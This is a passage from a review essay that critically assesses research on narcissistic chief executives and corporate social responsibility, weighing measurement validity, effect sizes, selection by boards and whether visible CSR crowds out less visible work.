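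Buyl and colleagues tried to check the mechanism. If liberal economies make shareholders the main audience, chief executives there should talk more about creating value for shareholders, and narcissists most of all. They counted such language in the companies' letters to shareholders. Narcissistic leaders did use more of it in liberal economies, and the difference was smaller in more coordinated economies. But chief executives in general did not clearly use more of it in liberal economies than in coordinated ones (p = .558). Narcissists seem to have adjusted to a difference between audiences that is barely detectable in other leaders' letters. They may be more alert to it, or the difference may not be the one the theory describes.

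A stronger test would follow the same leaders as their audience's tastes change. This would avoid most of the problems of comparing Germany with America, because the companies and leaders would stay the same. Buyl and her co-authors point to the recent backlash against CSR, mostly in the United States, and expect narcissistic chief executives to be among the first to cut back. Their data end in 2023, too early to examine this fully.

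### Praise from the press

Research on American companies comes closer to measuring praise itself. In *Chasing – Or Escaping – The Limelight of Sustainability Media Attention*, Gloor, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied what narcissistic chief executives do after the media praise their company's sustainability record. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Why the same CEO personality trait can have opposite effects* (2026), the project consisted of six studies. The largest used about 8,800 observations of 1,392 listed companies and 1,778 chief executives between 2001 and 2015, and the team also ran an experiment with more than 500 executives.

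When the coverage was positive, more narcissistic men tended to improve their companies' environmental performance further, while more narcissistic women tended to scale back their efforts. The companies with the best environmental performance had female chief executives who were not especially narcissistic.

The men behaved as both the acclaim view and the audience view would predict. The women's behaviour is hard to explain with a simple version of either view, because they did less of what had earned them praise. Gloor and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the praise is worth to each group. People tend to give women in senior positions less credit than men for similar achievements, or judge them more harshly, and narcissists are especially sensitive to this. A woman who gets a favourable article but little personal recognition may decide to look for admiration elsewhere.

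On this account, the audience still drives the behaviour, but praise for the company differs from praise for its leader. This is plausible, but it can fit either response to praise, as can the explanation of why the most narcissistic leaders do less CSR. To test it, researchers need to measure how much personal credit each leader received and check whether that predicts what the leader does next, whatever the leader's sex.

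Women also ran only a small minority of large American companies in those years, so the panel provides far less evidence about narcissistic women than about narcissistic men. The experiment helps because researchers can recruit as many women as they need and decide who receives which information. Executives may still choose differently in an experiment than a chief executive would with a real budget and board.

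The University of St.Gallen suggests that boards present sustainability as a chance for prestige, backed by incentives and oversight. But it prefers emphasising collaboration to relying on attention, because attention tends to feed narcissism. Praising the right things may therefore not be enough to fix the problem, and the same favourable article could encourage one leader and put off another.

### Leaders who crave attention and leaders who avoid it

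Some psychologists divide narcissism into two forms. Grandiose narcissists openly seek attention and admiration. Vulnerable narcissists feel just as important and entitled, but they are withdrawn and hypersensitive, and they protect their self-image by avoiding attention. One person can show traits of both. If the distinction holds for chief executives, public praise should tempt only the grandiose ones.

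In *Narcissism at the Helm*, Villalba-Ríos, Vecino-Gravel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Spanish listed companies. Incomplete data reduced their sample from 127 companies and 167 chief executives to 46 companies and 54 chief executives, with 214 firm-years between 2015 and 2020. The outcome they measured was an environmental rating from 0 to 100 by the ratings company CSRHub.

The researchers measured grandiose narcissism by the chief executive's photograph, mentions in press releases and use of "I" rather than "we" in letters. They measured vulnerable narcissism by a single item, the chief executive's cash pay relative to that of other top executives. They reasoned that a leader who avoids attention will look to money for confirmation of superiority.

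Grandiose narcissism one standard deviation higher was associated with an environmental rating 1.015 points higher, and vulnerable narcissism one standard deviation higher with a rating 0.909 points lower. Both differences are small compared with the ratings' standard deviation of about 8 points, and both are uncertain. The researchers report the first as significant at the lenient .10 level, but it is only about 1.5 times its standard error, which is too small to be significant at that level in the usual two-sided test.

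A larger problem is that the result for vulnerable narcissism changes direction depending on whether the chief executive also chairs the board. One standard deviation more vulnerable narcissism went with a rating about 3.9 points lower among chief executives who chaired the board, but 1.9 points higher among those who did not. Villalba-Ríos and colleagues argue that chairing the board gives withdrawn leaders more power to neglect the environment. That could explain a weaker effect among the others, but not an opposite one. If high relative pay indicated that a leader avoids public causes, it should not go with better environmental performance in any large group of leaders.

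So the Spanish evidence does little to show that narcissists come in two kinds with opposite effects. The distinction is still worth keeping in mind, because the audience view depends on leaders wanting to be seen. A leader who wants only to avoid embarrassment might respond to criticism and ignore praise, so a board would need a different approach.

### An audience can reward only what it can see

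Defenders of the acclaim view can reasonably reply that even if narcissistic leaders in Germany do more strategic CSR than their peers, they may still be seeking praise, because strategic CSR is visible despite being slow and expensive. Rating companies rely heavily on what firms publish, so a firm gets little credit for work it never reports. A German chief executive who cuts emissions can announce the figures every year. On this reading, narcissistic leaders do visible work everywhere, and countries differ only in which kind people prefer.

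In *The impact of chief executive officer narcissism on environmental, social, and governance reporting*, Kind, Zeppenfeld and Lueg studied 57 large and medium-sized German companies from 2016 to 2020 and found that those with more narcissistic chief executives reported less on environmental and governance matters. That is odd if these leaders want credit for strategic CSR. Supporters of the audience view could answer that Germans dislike boasting and want action, so silence may win approval. But a leader can't win approval for action that nobody knows about. The study also measured reporting, not conduct, so its results would fit equally well if these leaders did less.

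The best answer to the acclaim view's reply is that some audiences see work that others don't. A union representative knows far more about safety on a factory floor than newspaper readers do. In coordinated economies such people have more influence over the company, so a leader may have reason to impress them with work that the public never hears about. The workforce score in the 18-country study, which covers training and working conditions as well as health and safety, gives this idea slight support. One more unit of narcissism is associated with a score 3.79 points lower at the American end of the index but about 1.3 points higher at the Austrian end. However, the score doesn't separate safety from the more visible items, and these estimates come from the same combined regression as the results that weakened when the researchers split the sample.

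If the audience view is right, changing what people praise is only part of the remedy. Someone with a reason to care, such as an auditor, a safety representative or a director who visits the plant, must also be able to inspect the work. Buyl and colleagues suggest that boards make clear what they value and tie pay to social and environmental targets. In their data, companies that linked at least one executive's pay to CSR targets had higher strategic CSR scores in both kinds of economy. But they did not test whether such pay changes what narcissistic leaders do, and companies that already take CSR seriously may be the ones that adopt it.

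Targets also bring back the visibility problem in another form. A chief executive whose bonus and reputation depend on a low number of reported accidents can either make the factory safer or discourage workers from reporting accidents. Either can lower the number, so the board can't tell which happened unless someone checks the factory as well as the report.

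## The case that the studies do not show what they claim

Both the acclaim view and the audience view assume that researchers can identify narcissistic chief executives. Sceptics doubt that they can. They add that the reported effects are small even if the measures work, and that the board of directors, which picks the chief executive, could be the real source of the company's CSR.

### What the narcissism index counts

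Chatterjee and Hambrick built their 2007 index from five items: the chief executive's photograph, prominence in press releases, relative cash pay, relative non-cash pay and use of "I" and "me" in interviews. They defended the items by matching them to statements in the Narcissistic Personality Inventory. For instance, someone who agrees with "I like to look at myself in the mirror" should also enjoy a large photograph in the annual report. Later researchers dropped some items and added others, so "the narcissism index" now refers to several related measures.

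The table lists the index's items together with the main alternatives to it.

| Measure | How researchers score it | What else could change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph in the annual report | 1 for none, 2 for a group photo, 3 for a small photo of the chief executive alone, 4 for one larger than half a page | A designer's layout or a house style |
| Press releases | Mentions of the chief executive per thousand words | Fame, or a press office that always quotes the boss |
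| Relative pay | The chief executive's pay divided by that of the second-highest-paid executive | Power over the board, or a junior second-in-command |
| Pronouns | "I" relative to "we" in interviews or letters | The interviewer's questions, or a speechwriter |
| Signature size | Area around the signature divided by the letters in the name | Handwriting, or the space left on the page |
| Video ratings | Outsiders watch clips and fill in a narcissism scale | Media training, or a face the rater recognises |
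| Self-report | The executive answers a questionnaire | Reluctance to admit to unflattering traits |

Pay is the hardest item to defend. A board committee usually sets it, so high relative pay may show only that the chief executive has a lot of influence over the directors. Buyl, Boone and Wade (2019) found that relative pay among 92 American bank chief executives was either unrelated or negatively related to the other signs of narcissism, and they left it out. Villalba-Ríos and colleagues used high relative cash pay as their sign of vulnerable narcissism, the kind that avoids attention, although other researchers have used the same ratio to identify leaders who seek it.

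The press-release item is a particular problem in studies of CSR because more CSR could raise the leader's narcissism score. A company that endows a scholarship will probably announce it and quote the chief executive in the announcement. The researchers want to test the opposite effect, that of narcissism on CSR.

After 2007, most researchers dropped pronoun use from their measures of narcissism. Including it made the items in a measure less consistent with one another, there were often too few interviews, and interviews became more scripted after a 2002 US law tightened the rules on company reporting. More recent work also suggests that narcissists say "we" at least as often as other people do.

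### Whether the items agree with one another

If several items all reflect one trait, they should tend to rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha measures how far they do. For standardised items it equals

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Researchers usually look for an alpha of at least 0.7, which a four-item index reaches when the average correlation is about 0.37.

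One reviewer checked 43 studies that measured narcissism from company records, covering 14,956 chief executives. Only six, with 791 chief executives, reported an acceptable alpha (0.71 to 0.75), and even these often had mixed results on other tests, such as whether the same person scored similarly at different times. The other 37 had unacceptable reliability or reported no evidence of it. In ten studies, the reviewer calculated alphas of 0.58 or less that the original papers had left out. Ten used several items without showing that they agreed, and ten cited Chatterjee and Hambrick's index but used only one item. The reviewer then followed the original procedure on three new samples of chief executives and did not get acceptable results in any of them.

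The count of 37 makes the record look somewhat worse than it is, because a study that reports no alpha hasn't failed a test. The three failed replications are more damaging. Narcissists may show off in different ways, one with a large photograph and another with a large salary, in which case the items needn't correlate. But each item would then need its own evidence that it reflects narcissism.

### A test against the questionnaire

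Researchers looked for such evidence by having people make the choices behind the index and complete the Narcissistic Personality Inventory. They asked 601 online workers, mostly Americans, to imagine running one of the 500 largest companies in the United States. Each participant chose a photograph and its size for the annual report, picked quotations for six press releases, and set pay for themselves and their second-in-command. Participants made these choices for three simulated years, in which the company performed well, moderately or badly, and then completed the questionnaire.

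The index correlated at 0.26 with the narcissism questionnaire, so the two share about 7% of their variance. No single item correlated with the questionnaire above 0.19. The index's correlations with psychopathy (0.17) and Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others (0.15), were not much weaker. The items' correlations with one another were only 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03, which give an alpha of 0.17.

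The researchers repeated a shorter version with 97 German managing directors and chief executives, mostly of small and medium-sized companies. The index and the questionnaire correlated at only 0.15, and with so few people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.34. Alpha was negative (−0.39), mainly because the executives who awarded themselves relatively more pay quoted themselves less.

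The same person can also get a different score on the index depending on how the company performed that year. The online workers made themselves more prominent after a simulated good year than after a bad one, by about a quarter of the index's standard deviation, while the German executives made themselves more prominent after a bad year. The researchers suggest that German norms encourage leaders to share credit and accept blame.

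Nobody's real salary or reputation was at stake in the simulation, which is an obvious weakness. Its items were also far less consistent with each other than those in the six studies that reported acceptable alphas, so it may not reproduce how these choices go together in real companies. Earlier checks had found much closer agreement between the index and outside opinion. Chatterjee and Hambrick gave five securities analysts a short definition of narcissism and asked them to rate 39 chief executives, and the ratings correlated with the index at 0.82. Zhu and Chen (2015) had two psychologists watch 76 interviews with 24 chief executives and got a correlation of 0.84.

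The small sample sizes that sceptics object to can't explain the gap. Even with 24 people, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.93, well above 0.26. A more convincing explanation is that analysts and psychologists judge a chief executive's public image, and the index is built from parts of that image. When Petrenko and colleagues kept names out of their videos, the ratings correlated with the index at only about 0.40. That result fits this explanation, though the comparison is loose because their sample and raters were different.

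The index may therefore be fairly good at identifying leaders who come across as narcissistic but poor at identifying those who describe themselves that way. Coming across as narcissistic is not enough to support the acclaim view that leaders crave admiration, since the job or the press office can require a leader to seem grand in public.

### The LinkedIn measure

Junge et al. offer the best recent defence of measuring narcissism from traces. They counted five things on executives' LinkedIn profiles: pictures of the executive, words in the "About" section, jobs, skills, and credentials such as awards and patents. They searched for 14,115 executives at large American companies and found profiles for 11,705.

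Their new five-item measure had an alpha of 0.80. In a random sample of 147 chief executives, it correlated at 0.54 with Chatterjee and Hambrick's 2007 index and 0.62 with the 2011 version, but only 0.21 with signature size.

Junge et al. also answer the objection that public relations staff might write the profiles. In 50 random profiles, only four background pictures showed the company's name, slogan or product, while others showed lakes, mountains or what seemed to be the executive's family. Fewer than a fifth of the "About" sections mentioned the company. Profiles also differed widely among executives at the same company, which would be odd if one department wrote them all. A press office also has little reason to list the jobs a chief executive held at competitors.

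This is a good answer to the worry about designers and press offices, but the high alpha is weaker evidence than it seems. About 17% of the executives had no profile, and the researchers gave them zero on all five items. Those zeros alone make the items correlate, whether or not they measure narcissism.

The researchers justify scoring people without a profile as zero partly by noting that the correlations with Chatterjee and Hambrick's indices fell when they left those people out, from 0.62 to 0.51 for the 2011 version. But the correlation with signature size rose from 0.21 to 0.24, and the correlation with the index that Buyl, Boone and Wade used for bank executives rose from 0.45 to 0.58. So whether a missing profile suggests modesty depends on which older measure is used for comparison.

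None of the 147 chief executives took a narcissism questionnaire as part of this check, and agreement with the older index is not a substitute. If the index correlates at 0.26 with the questionnaire and at 0.62 with the LinkedIn measure, the correlation between the LinkedIn measure and the questionnaire could be anywhere from about −0.60 to 0.92. The index and the LinkedIn measure both assess public self-presentation, and they clearly have something in common. It may be narcissism, or it may just be a habit of self-promotion that sociable and ambitious people also have.

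### An index made mostly of signatures

The best comparison of countries has the same problems. The narcissism index in *How institutional context affects narcissistic CEOs’ CSR activities* averages three items: the photograph score, the size of the chief executive's signature, and the number of signatures under the letter to shareholders, reversed so that fewer signatures give a higher score. The researchers left out pay because companies outside the United States didn't report it consistently. They considered rating videos instead, but when they looked for clips of 100 chief executives from outside the United States and Britain, they found nothing suitable for 43.

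A factor analysis estimates a common influence behind a set of items and gives each item a loading, which is its correlation with that influence. The loadings were 0.77 for signature size and 0.78 for the number of signatures, but only 0.23 for the photograph. The photograph therefore shares about 5% of its variance (0.23 squared) with the common influence, which almost entirely reflects the two signature measures.

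The two signature items could be correlated simply because of layout, since a chief executive who signs alone has more room on the page than one who signs alongside several directors. Who signs the letter may also depend on local custom. If executives in some countries usually sign as a group, they will look less narcissistic than executives elsewhere, which is a problem in a study that compares countries.

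Buyl and colleagues checked the index against the wording of the letters. It correlated at 0.05 with the frequency of words from a dictionary of narcissistic rhetoric, such as words about vanity and superiority, which means the two share a quarter of 1% of their variance. They count this as support for the index. The correlation is statistically significant, but with a couple of thousand letters even a very weak correlation can be. The index correlated more strongly with words about money, at 0.12.

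They also point out that a chief executive's score stays fairly steady, with differences between chief executives accounting for 67% of the variation in the index. The scores are therefore not pure chance, but they could still reflect house style, since most chief executives appear in the data at a single company, whose annual report may keep the same design for years.

### Mixed findings and what they mean

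Weak measures would help explain why researchers keep disagreeing about narcissistic leaders. Cragun, Olsen and Wright (2019), in *Making CEO Narcissism Research Great*, reviewed the field and counted five ways of measuring the trait. They concluded that the findings were mixed and might depend on the measure used.

In a later meta-analysis of 124 studies, Pavlína Honsová, Aleš Kubíček and Daniela Pauknerová also could not determine whether narcissistic leaders help or harm company performance, according to Prague University of Economics and Business' *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*. Honsová attributes much of this to unreliable measures, such as signature size and the space a chief executive takes up in annual reports. Even the studies that used the more common narcissism index had conflicting results.

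Their meta-analysis did not cover CSR, but Honsová's interpretation bears on the audience view. Buyl and colleagues took the weak and inconsistent results on CSR as a sign that narcissists behave differently in different countries. Honsová warns that poor measurement can produce contradictory findings even when the effect doesn't vary from case to case.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by scoring the same chief executives with several measures. If countries really differ, each reasonable measure should show the same difference. If the difference comes from the measures instead, the results should change with the measure even within one country.

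### How small the effect is

In *Strategic Leaders and Corporate Social Responsibility*, a meta-analysis of 318 samples, Wang, Devine and colleagues (2024) examined how executive and board traits relate to CSR. They found a positive but small relationship between narcissism and CSR, and board characteristics were more strongly related to CSR than executive characteristics were. In *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility*, Ozgen, Sim and colleagues found that most of the chief executive characteristics they examined were significantly associated with CSR, but significant associations can be small.

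To illustrate a small effect, if the correlation between CEO narcissism and CSR were 0.10, narcissism would explain 1% of the variation in CSR between companies (0.10 squared is 0.01). Of two companies picked at random, the one with the more narcissistic CEO would do more CSR about 53 times in 100.

An effect of this size is also hard to detect. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real. At the 5% level, the number of independent observations they need is roughly

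n = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For a correlation of 0.10, z is 0.1003 and n is about 782. The same formula gives the smallest correlation that a study can reliably detect with a given sample size.

| Independent observations | Smallest correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 0.23 |
| 266 | 0.17 |
| 493 | 0.13 |
| 782 | 0.10 |

A study of ten companies could therefore detect only a very large effect. The 266 in the table is the number of chief executives that Tang and colleagues studied, and 493 is the number in the 18-country comparison. Both studies have far more firm-years, but repeated observations of the same person are not independent. In the 18-country comparison, each chief executive has a single narcissism score for all years, so the 2,628 firm-years contain only 493 separate scores. The formula is a rough guide, since controlling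 for a company's earlier CSR removes some noise and makes small effects easier to detect.

If journals prefer significant results, published estimates from small samples will also be too high on average. If the true correlation is 0.10, a simple test on 266 chief executives would reach significance only about 37% of the time, and only when the estimate exceeded about 0.12. This bias could be one reason why the early studies look more impressive than the meta-analysis.

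### Why a small correlation could still hide a large effect

Defenders can reasonably reply that a noisy measure makes a real effect look smaller than it is. If the noise is unrelated to CSR, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the correlation between the measure and the trait. Using the simulation's figure of 0.26 for the latter, an observed correlation of 0.10 would imply a true correlation of about 0.38 between narcissism and CSR, which would be large for a personality trait.

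The noise in the narcissism index is probably related to CSR. Larger companies tend to score differently on the index, and size is also related to many of the outcomes that researchers use the index to explain. Suppose company size correlates at 0.25 with the index and at 0.40 with CSR. Even if narcissism had no effect, the index would correlate with CSR at 0.25 × 0.40, or 0.10. A correlation of 0.10 can therefore come from a substantial effect shrunk by poor measurement, or from no effect.

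Researchers routinely control for company size, which deals with this example. A chief executive's power and fame are harder to control for because the usual measures of them, such as relative pay and press coverage, are also used in the narcissism index. Without a better measure, researchers can't tell from the size of the correlation whether it reflects narcissism.

There could also be a curved relationship even if the average correlation is small. Al-Shammari, Rasheed and Banerjee reported that CSR rose with narcissism up to a point and then fell. If the peak lay near the middle of the range, the correlation would be close to zero, because it measures only straight-line relationships. A single pooled number could therefore miss a real pattern. But a curve also gives researchers an extra way to fit their data, so the peak needs to appear in roughly the same place in a new sample, preferably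 with a different measure.

### What the 30% figure covers

Wernicke and colleagues find that chief executives account for about 30% of the variation in CSR, but that figure is not an estimate of the effect of narcissism. Their regression gives each chief executive a separate indicator, which picks up everything distinctive about the company's CSR during that person's tenure. This includes the effects of the leader's politics, upbringing, religious beliefs and any narcissism, as well as events that merely coincided with the tenure.

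The figure also depends heavily on the method. Wernicke and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that scores 5 under its first chief executive, 10 under the second and 12 under the third. Traditional methods compare the second leader with the company's overall average of 9 and credit that leader with 1 point. They prefer to compare each leader with the previous one, which gives the second leader 5 points. They reason sensibly that a leader should not look worse because a successor did well, but their method attributes to leaders some changes that other methods attribute to the company.

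With those other methods, the chief executive's share ranged from 6.8% to 22.3%. The 6.8% estimate came from the strictest test, which counts only patterns that follow leaders from one company to another. That estimate is uncertain because only 48 chief executives in the data had run two of the companies. People who move between top jobs may also be unusual.

These shares set an upper limit on how much any one trait can explain. If narcissism explained the whole 30%, its correlation with CSR would be about 0.55. If it explained the whole 6.8%, the correlation would be about 0.26. With a correlation of 0.10, narcissism would account for around a thirtieth of the larger share and a seventh of the smaller one. Narcissism could matter in either case, but the 30% figure is not evidence that it does.

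### Boards choose their leaders

Even a perfect measure of narcissism would not establish that narcissistic chief executives cause CSR to rise. If a board has already decided to spend more on donations and hires a showy chief executive to be the face of the campaign, CSR would have risen under a modest leader as well. Wang and colleagues found that board characteristics are more strongly related to CSR than executive ones, which gives this concern some support.

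The company's circumstances can also affect the scores, as they did in the simulation. A good year may lead to both a larger photograph of the chief executive and a larger charity budget. Of 23 papers that used the narcissism index, only 12 discussed such problems or controlled for at least some of the likely causes.

Wernicke and colleagues tested whether boards had caused the changes in CSR that the researchers had credited to chief executives. They selected 359 successions that followed a death, a health problem or an ordinary retirement, reasoning that the board had not pushed out the old leader to change course. Chief executives still accounted for 26.9% of the variation in CSR, close to the original 29.8%.

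This shows that the larger figure doesn't come mainly from boards that dismiss a leader and change policy at the same time. But a death or retirement determines only the timing of the old chief executive's departure. The board still chooses the successor and can appoint someone who suits plans it already has.

Wernicke and colleagues also note that several researchers, including Petrenko and Tang, looked for signs that companies with scandals or a poor CSR record appoint particular kinds of leader and found none. This is useful evidence against one form of selection, but weaker evidence against another, in which boards choose a leader to suit their plans, because those plans may not show up in the company's past record.

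### What the statistical corrections can fix

Researchers who can't assign leaders at random often look for an instrument, a factor that affects how narcissistic the chief executive is but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose, for example, that the instrument is the value of a company's art collection. Companies with large collections appoint chief executives who score 0.2 points higher on narcissism, and these companies score 0.1 points higher on CSR. If the difference in leaders is the only reason for the difference in CSR, one point of narcissism raises CSR by 0.1 / 0.2, or 0.5 points.

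Suppose that half of the CSR difference, 0.05 points, arises because companies that buy art for prestige also sponsor museums, whoever is in charge. The true effect is then 0.05 / 0.2, or 0.25, which is half the researchers' estimate. A weaker link between the instrument and narcissism would magnify such an error, because the researchers would be dividing by a smaller number. They can't fully test the assumption from the data, because they don't observe the plans and tastes that would violate it.

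Junge et al. used a related method called a control function to study whether narcissistic chief executives lose more of their senior colleagues. They first predicted each chief executive's narcissism score from an instrument and ordinary facts about the company and its leaders. The part of the score that this prediction missed should contain any hidden reasons for the match between leader and company, so they added it to their main regression as a control. The method suits outcomes that are counts, such as the number of departures, but relies on the same untestable assumption about the instrument.

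Tang and colleagues compared each company with itself over time. This avoids the need for an instrumental variable, but it can't separate the effect of a new leader's narcissism from that of a change in strategy that arrives with the leader. Their test of how leaders respond to linked companies is less exposed to this problem.

Even so, that test used the narcissism index, and the researchers who ran the simulation list the study among those that reported neither an alpha nor a check against another measure of narcissism. Correcting for selection does not solve this problem, because if the index mostly measures a chief executive's power, even a flawless instrument would accurately estimate the effect of power on CSR, and researchers would still report it as the effect of narcissism.

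## Whether visible work crowds out work nobody sees

A chief executive who puts more money and time into projects that win applause may leave less of both for safety, internal controls and training. The acclaim view makes this likely, because unseen work brings no admiration. On the audience view, it depends on who is watching. Sceptics about the measures would look for another cause of this pattern, such as fast growth or an unusually powerful chief executive.

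### Three different claims

Someone who says that narcissistic leaders favour visible work could mean that these leaders:

1. add visible work
2. add no low-visibility work
3. take resources away from low-visibility work to pay for visible work

Only taking resources away is crowding out. The invented budgets below, in millions of dollars, show how the possibilities differ.

| | Visible work | Low-visibility work | Visible share |
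|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new leader | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Leader adds both kinds | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| Leader adds visible work only | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Leader moves money to visible work | 6 | 4 | 60% |

If a CEO adds only visible work, that work's share of the budget can rise from 40% to 50% without any cut to other work. A study of which kind of work a company emphasises therefore can't show that visible work has crowded out other work.

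Low-visibility spending can fall without being crowded out by visible work. A CEO might cut $2 million from safety to raise profits and separately decide to donate $2 million. The budget would look the same as if the donations had crowded out safety spending, but cancelling them would not restore the safety money.

Visible work may not often crowd out work nobody sees. Donations usually cost little compared with running a workforce, and different people tend to control the two budgets. Failures in low-visibility work, such as a factory fire, are also very visible, so a leader who dreads bad publicity has a selfish reason to prevent them. Time may be scarcer than money, however. A chief executive can donate to a hospital without cutting the safety budget, but attending a gala leaves less time for plant inspections.

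### External and internal work

In *CEO narcissism and corporate social responsibility*, Al-Shammari, Rasheed and Al-Shammari (2019) separated CSR directed outside the company from CSR directed inside it. They studied 134 chief executives of Fortune 500 companies from 2008 to 2013. Companies with more narcissistic chief executives did more CSR overall and more external CSR. The relationship between narcissism and internal CSR was negative but not statistically significant.

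This supports the claim that narcissistic leaders add visible work. It is also consistent with the idea that they add no low-visibility work, but a sample of 134 leaders is too small to establish that. A simple test on a sample of that size can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.24 or stronger, positive or negative. If the true correlation between narcissism and internal CSR were −0.10, the test would miss it about four times in five. Narcissistic leaders could therefore be doing less internal CSR than other leaders, even though the result was insignificant.

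External work is also not always visible. Outsiders benefit from a filter on a factory chimney but may never notice it. Internal work can attract publicity, for example when a company does well in a ranking of employers.

*How CEO narcissism affects corporate social responsibility choice?* (Chen, Zhang and Jia, 2021) divides CSR differently, into embedded and peripheral. Embedded CSR, such as a less polluting production process, is part of a company's strategy and daily operations. Peripheral CSR, such as a donation or a volunteering day, is separate from the main business. This is close to the distinction between strategic CSR and philanthropy in the 18-country comparison.

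Chen and colleagues studied 4,792 firm-years of data from Chinese manufacturers. Firms with more narcissistic CEOs did more peripheral CSR and significantly less embedded CSR. The finding on embedded CSR goes further than the American result.

Both patterns were stronger where the chief executive also chaired the board. This is some evidence that the chief executive's preferences cause them, since a more powerful chief executive can impose more of those preferences. Embedded CSR fell less in family-owned companies, perhaps because families who plan to pass a company on protect work that takes longer to produce benefits.

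Chen and colleagues predict that, because attention is limited, narcissistic leaders will give more of it to peripheral work and less to embedded work. Peripheral work would then crowd out embedded work by taking up the leader's time. But nobody observed how these leaders spent their time, and embedded work is not necessarily hidden. An electric car, for example, is embedded in a carmaker's business and appears in its advertisements.

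The 18-country comparison only weakly supports this pattern outside China, because the fall in strategic CSR under narcissistic American leaders disappeared when the researchers analysed liberal economies separately.

### Donations and employee welfare in China

Gao, Gao and colleagues examined charitable donations and spending on employees in *Influence of Narcissistic CEOs on Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Choices*, using 605 observations of Chinese listed companies between 2010 and 2019. Graduate students in psychology watched five- to ten-minute videos of the chief executives and rated the executives' narcissism on a 16-item scale. The researchers measured employee welfare as the company's spending on employees' social insurance divided by its operating income.

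A one-unit increase in narcissism was associated with a 0.284 increase in log donations (p < .05) and a 0.006 decrease in the welfare ratio (p < .01). In *Chairman Narcissism and Social Responsibility Choices* (2023), the same team found the same pattern for chairmen in 1,212 observations. To make the results easier to compare, the table gives the change in each outcome for a one-standard-deviation increase in narcissism.

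| | External CSR | Internal CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | +0.06 | −0.23 |
| Chairmen | +0.06 | −0.07 |

For chief executives, the fall in employee welfare is nearly four times the rise in donations. The rise also depends on the control variables. Without them, narcissism's correlation with donations was only 0.021, compared with −0.246 for employee welfare. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that companies with narcissistic leaders do less for employees than it does that they donate more.

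The welfare measure has serious problems, however. Chinese law requires employers to contribute to social insurance, so a low figure may mean that a company is evading the law rather than choosing to be less generous. The median company's figure also rounds to zero, which is implausibly low for a legally required payment, so the variable probably misses much of what companies pay.

Growth could also produce both results. Suppose a company has an income of $100 million, spends $1 million on social insurance and donates $100,000. Its income then rises to $125 million while its staff and their insurance stay the same, and it raises donations in proportion, to $125,000. The welfare ratio falls from 1% to 0.8%, although no employee has lost anything. Gao and colleagues controlled for the number of employees but not for income, so they can't rule this out. If narcissistic chief executives run companies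 with high income per employee, those companies' welfare ratios will look low.

The narcissism scale is doubtful as well. Its items include whether the executive "has a high reputation in the industry" and whether he or she is more capable than others. A famous and able leader could score highly on both without being narcissistic.

Donations may also have a practical purpose, since Gao and colleagues suggest that they help a company win support from local banks and governments. A leader who donates to get a loan is pleasing an audience, but not to gain admiration.

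Both studies tested whether outside scrutiny affects the link between narcissism and each outcome. The link was weaker where legal protection was stronger and where more financial analysts followed the company, as the audience view would predict if lawyers and analysts notice how a company treats its staff. But the estimates for analysts are hard to believe. For companies at the bottom of the analyst coverage scale, they imply that one more unit of narcissism lowers the internal CSR score by 36 points, when scores in the sample ranged only from 0 to about 21.

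### Whether the money moved

Gao and colleagues argue explicitly that because a company's money is limited, excessive donations crowd out spending on employees. But they ran separate regressions for donations and employee welfare, and neither shows whether the companies that increased their donations were the ones that spent less on staff.

If companies routinely paid for donations by cutting employee welfare, those that gave more should tend to spend less on it. The correlation between donations and welfare spending was −0.079 in the study of chief executives and 0.01 in the study of chairmen. Both are close to zero, so there is no sign of a general trade-off.

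These correlations don't rule out crowding out under narcissistic leaders. Prosperous companies can afford more of everything, which could conceal a trade-off, and most of the leaders in the sample might balance the two kinds of spending well. A better test would ask whether the relationship between them changes with narcissism:

low-visibility spending = a + b × visible spending + c × narcissism + d × (visible spending × narcissism)

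Crowding out requires the total change in low-visibility spending, b + d × narcissism, to be negative. A negative d alone doesn't guarantee this. In a hypothetical case where b is 0.1 and d is −0.3, an extra dollar of donations would be associated with 10 cents more spending on safety under a leader who scores 0 on narcissism, but 20 cents less under one who scores 1.

Even if a company donated more and cut its safety budget, that would not prove that the donation caused the cut, since the same leader decides on both. Researchers could compare how narcissistic and other leaders change safety budgets after an earthquake puts their companies under sudden pressure to donate. If donations take money from safety, the cuts should follow the donations and be larger where the donations were larger.

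The Chinese results support the claim that companies do less low-visibility work under narcissistic leaders, rather than merely adding none. Without such a test, though, they don't show that visible work took the resources, because leaders who care little about employees might spend less on them even if they gave nothing to charity.

### What media coverage adds

Comparing activities by how much the press writes about them should test the effect of visibility more directly. Tang and colleagues did something like this in a follow-up to their test of how narcissistic leaders respond to companies that share directors with their own. They searched four newspapers and magazines for articles published between 1995 and 2014 on each of the seven KLD categories.

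Coverage held steady or grew for community, diversity, employee relations, human rights and the environment, but fell for corporate governance and product quality. The researchers then estimated separately how the effect of narcissism changed with each additional linked company that did more CSR.

| | Five categories with steady or growing coverage | Two categories with falling coverage |
|---|---|---|
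| Change in the effect of narcissism | −0.152 (p = .030) | −0.050 (p = .168) |

Tang and colleagues take this as support for their view that narcissistic leaders respond mainly where the press is paying attention. But one result can be statistically significant and another insignificant even when the true effects are the same, because each p-value is from a test of whether that estimate differs from zero, not from the other estimate.

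Part of the gap between −0.152 and −0.050 arises because the first figure adds up five categories and the second adds up two. The average per category is about −0.030 for the first and −0.025 for the second.

Whether chance could produce that difference depends on the standard errors. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.014 and 0.018 per category. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is

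√(0.014² + 0.018²) ≈ 0.023

The difference is therefore about a quarter of its standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large around 80% of the time. This is only a rough check, because both estimates come from the same companies and are probably correlated. A proper test would run a single regression with the gap between a company's average scores in the two groups as the outcome. If narcissistic leaders respond more strongly where coverage is growing, the peer interaction in that regression should be clearly different from zero.

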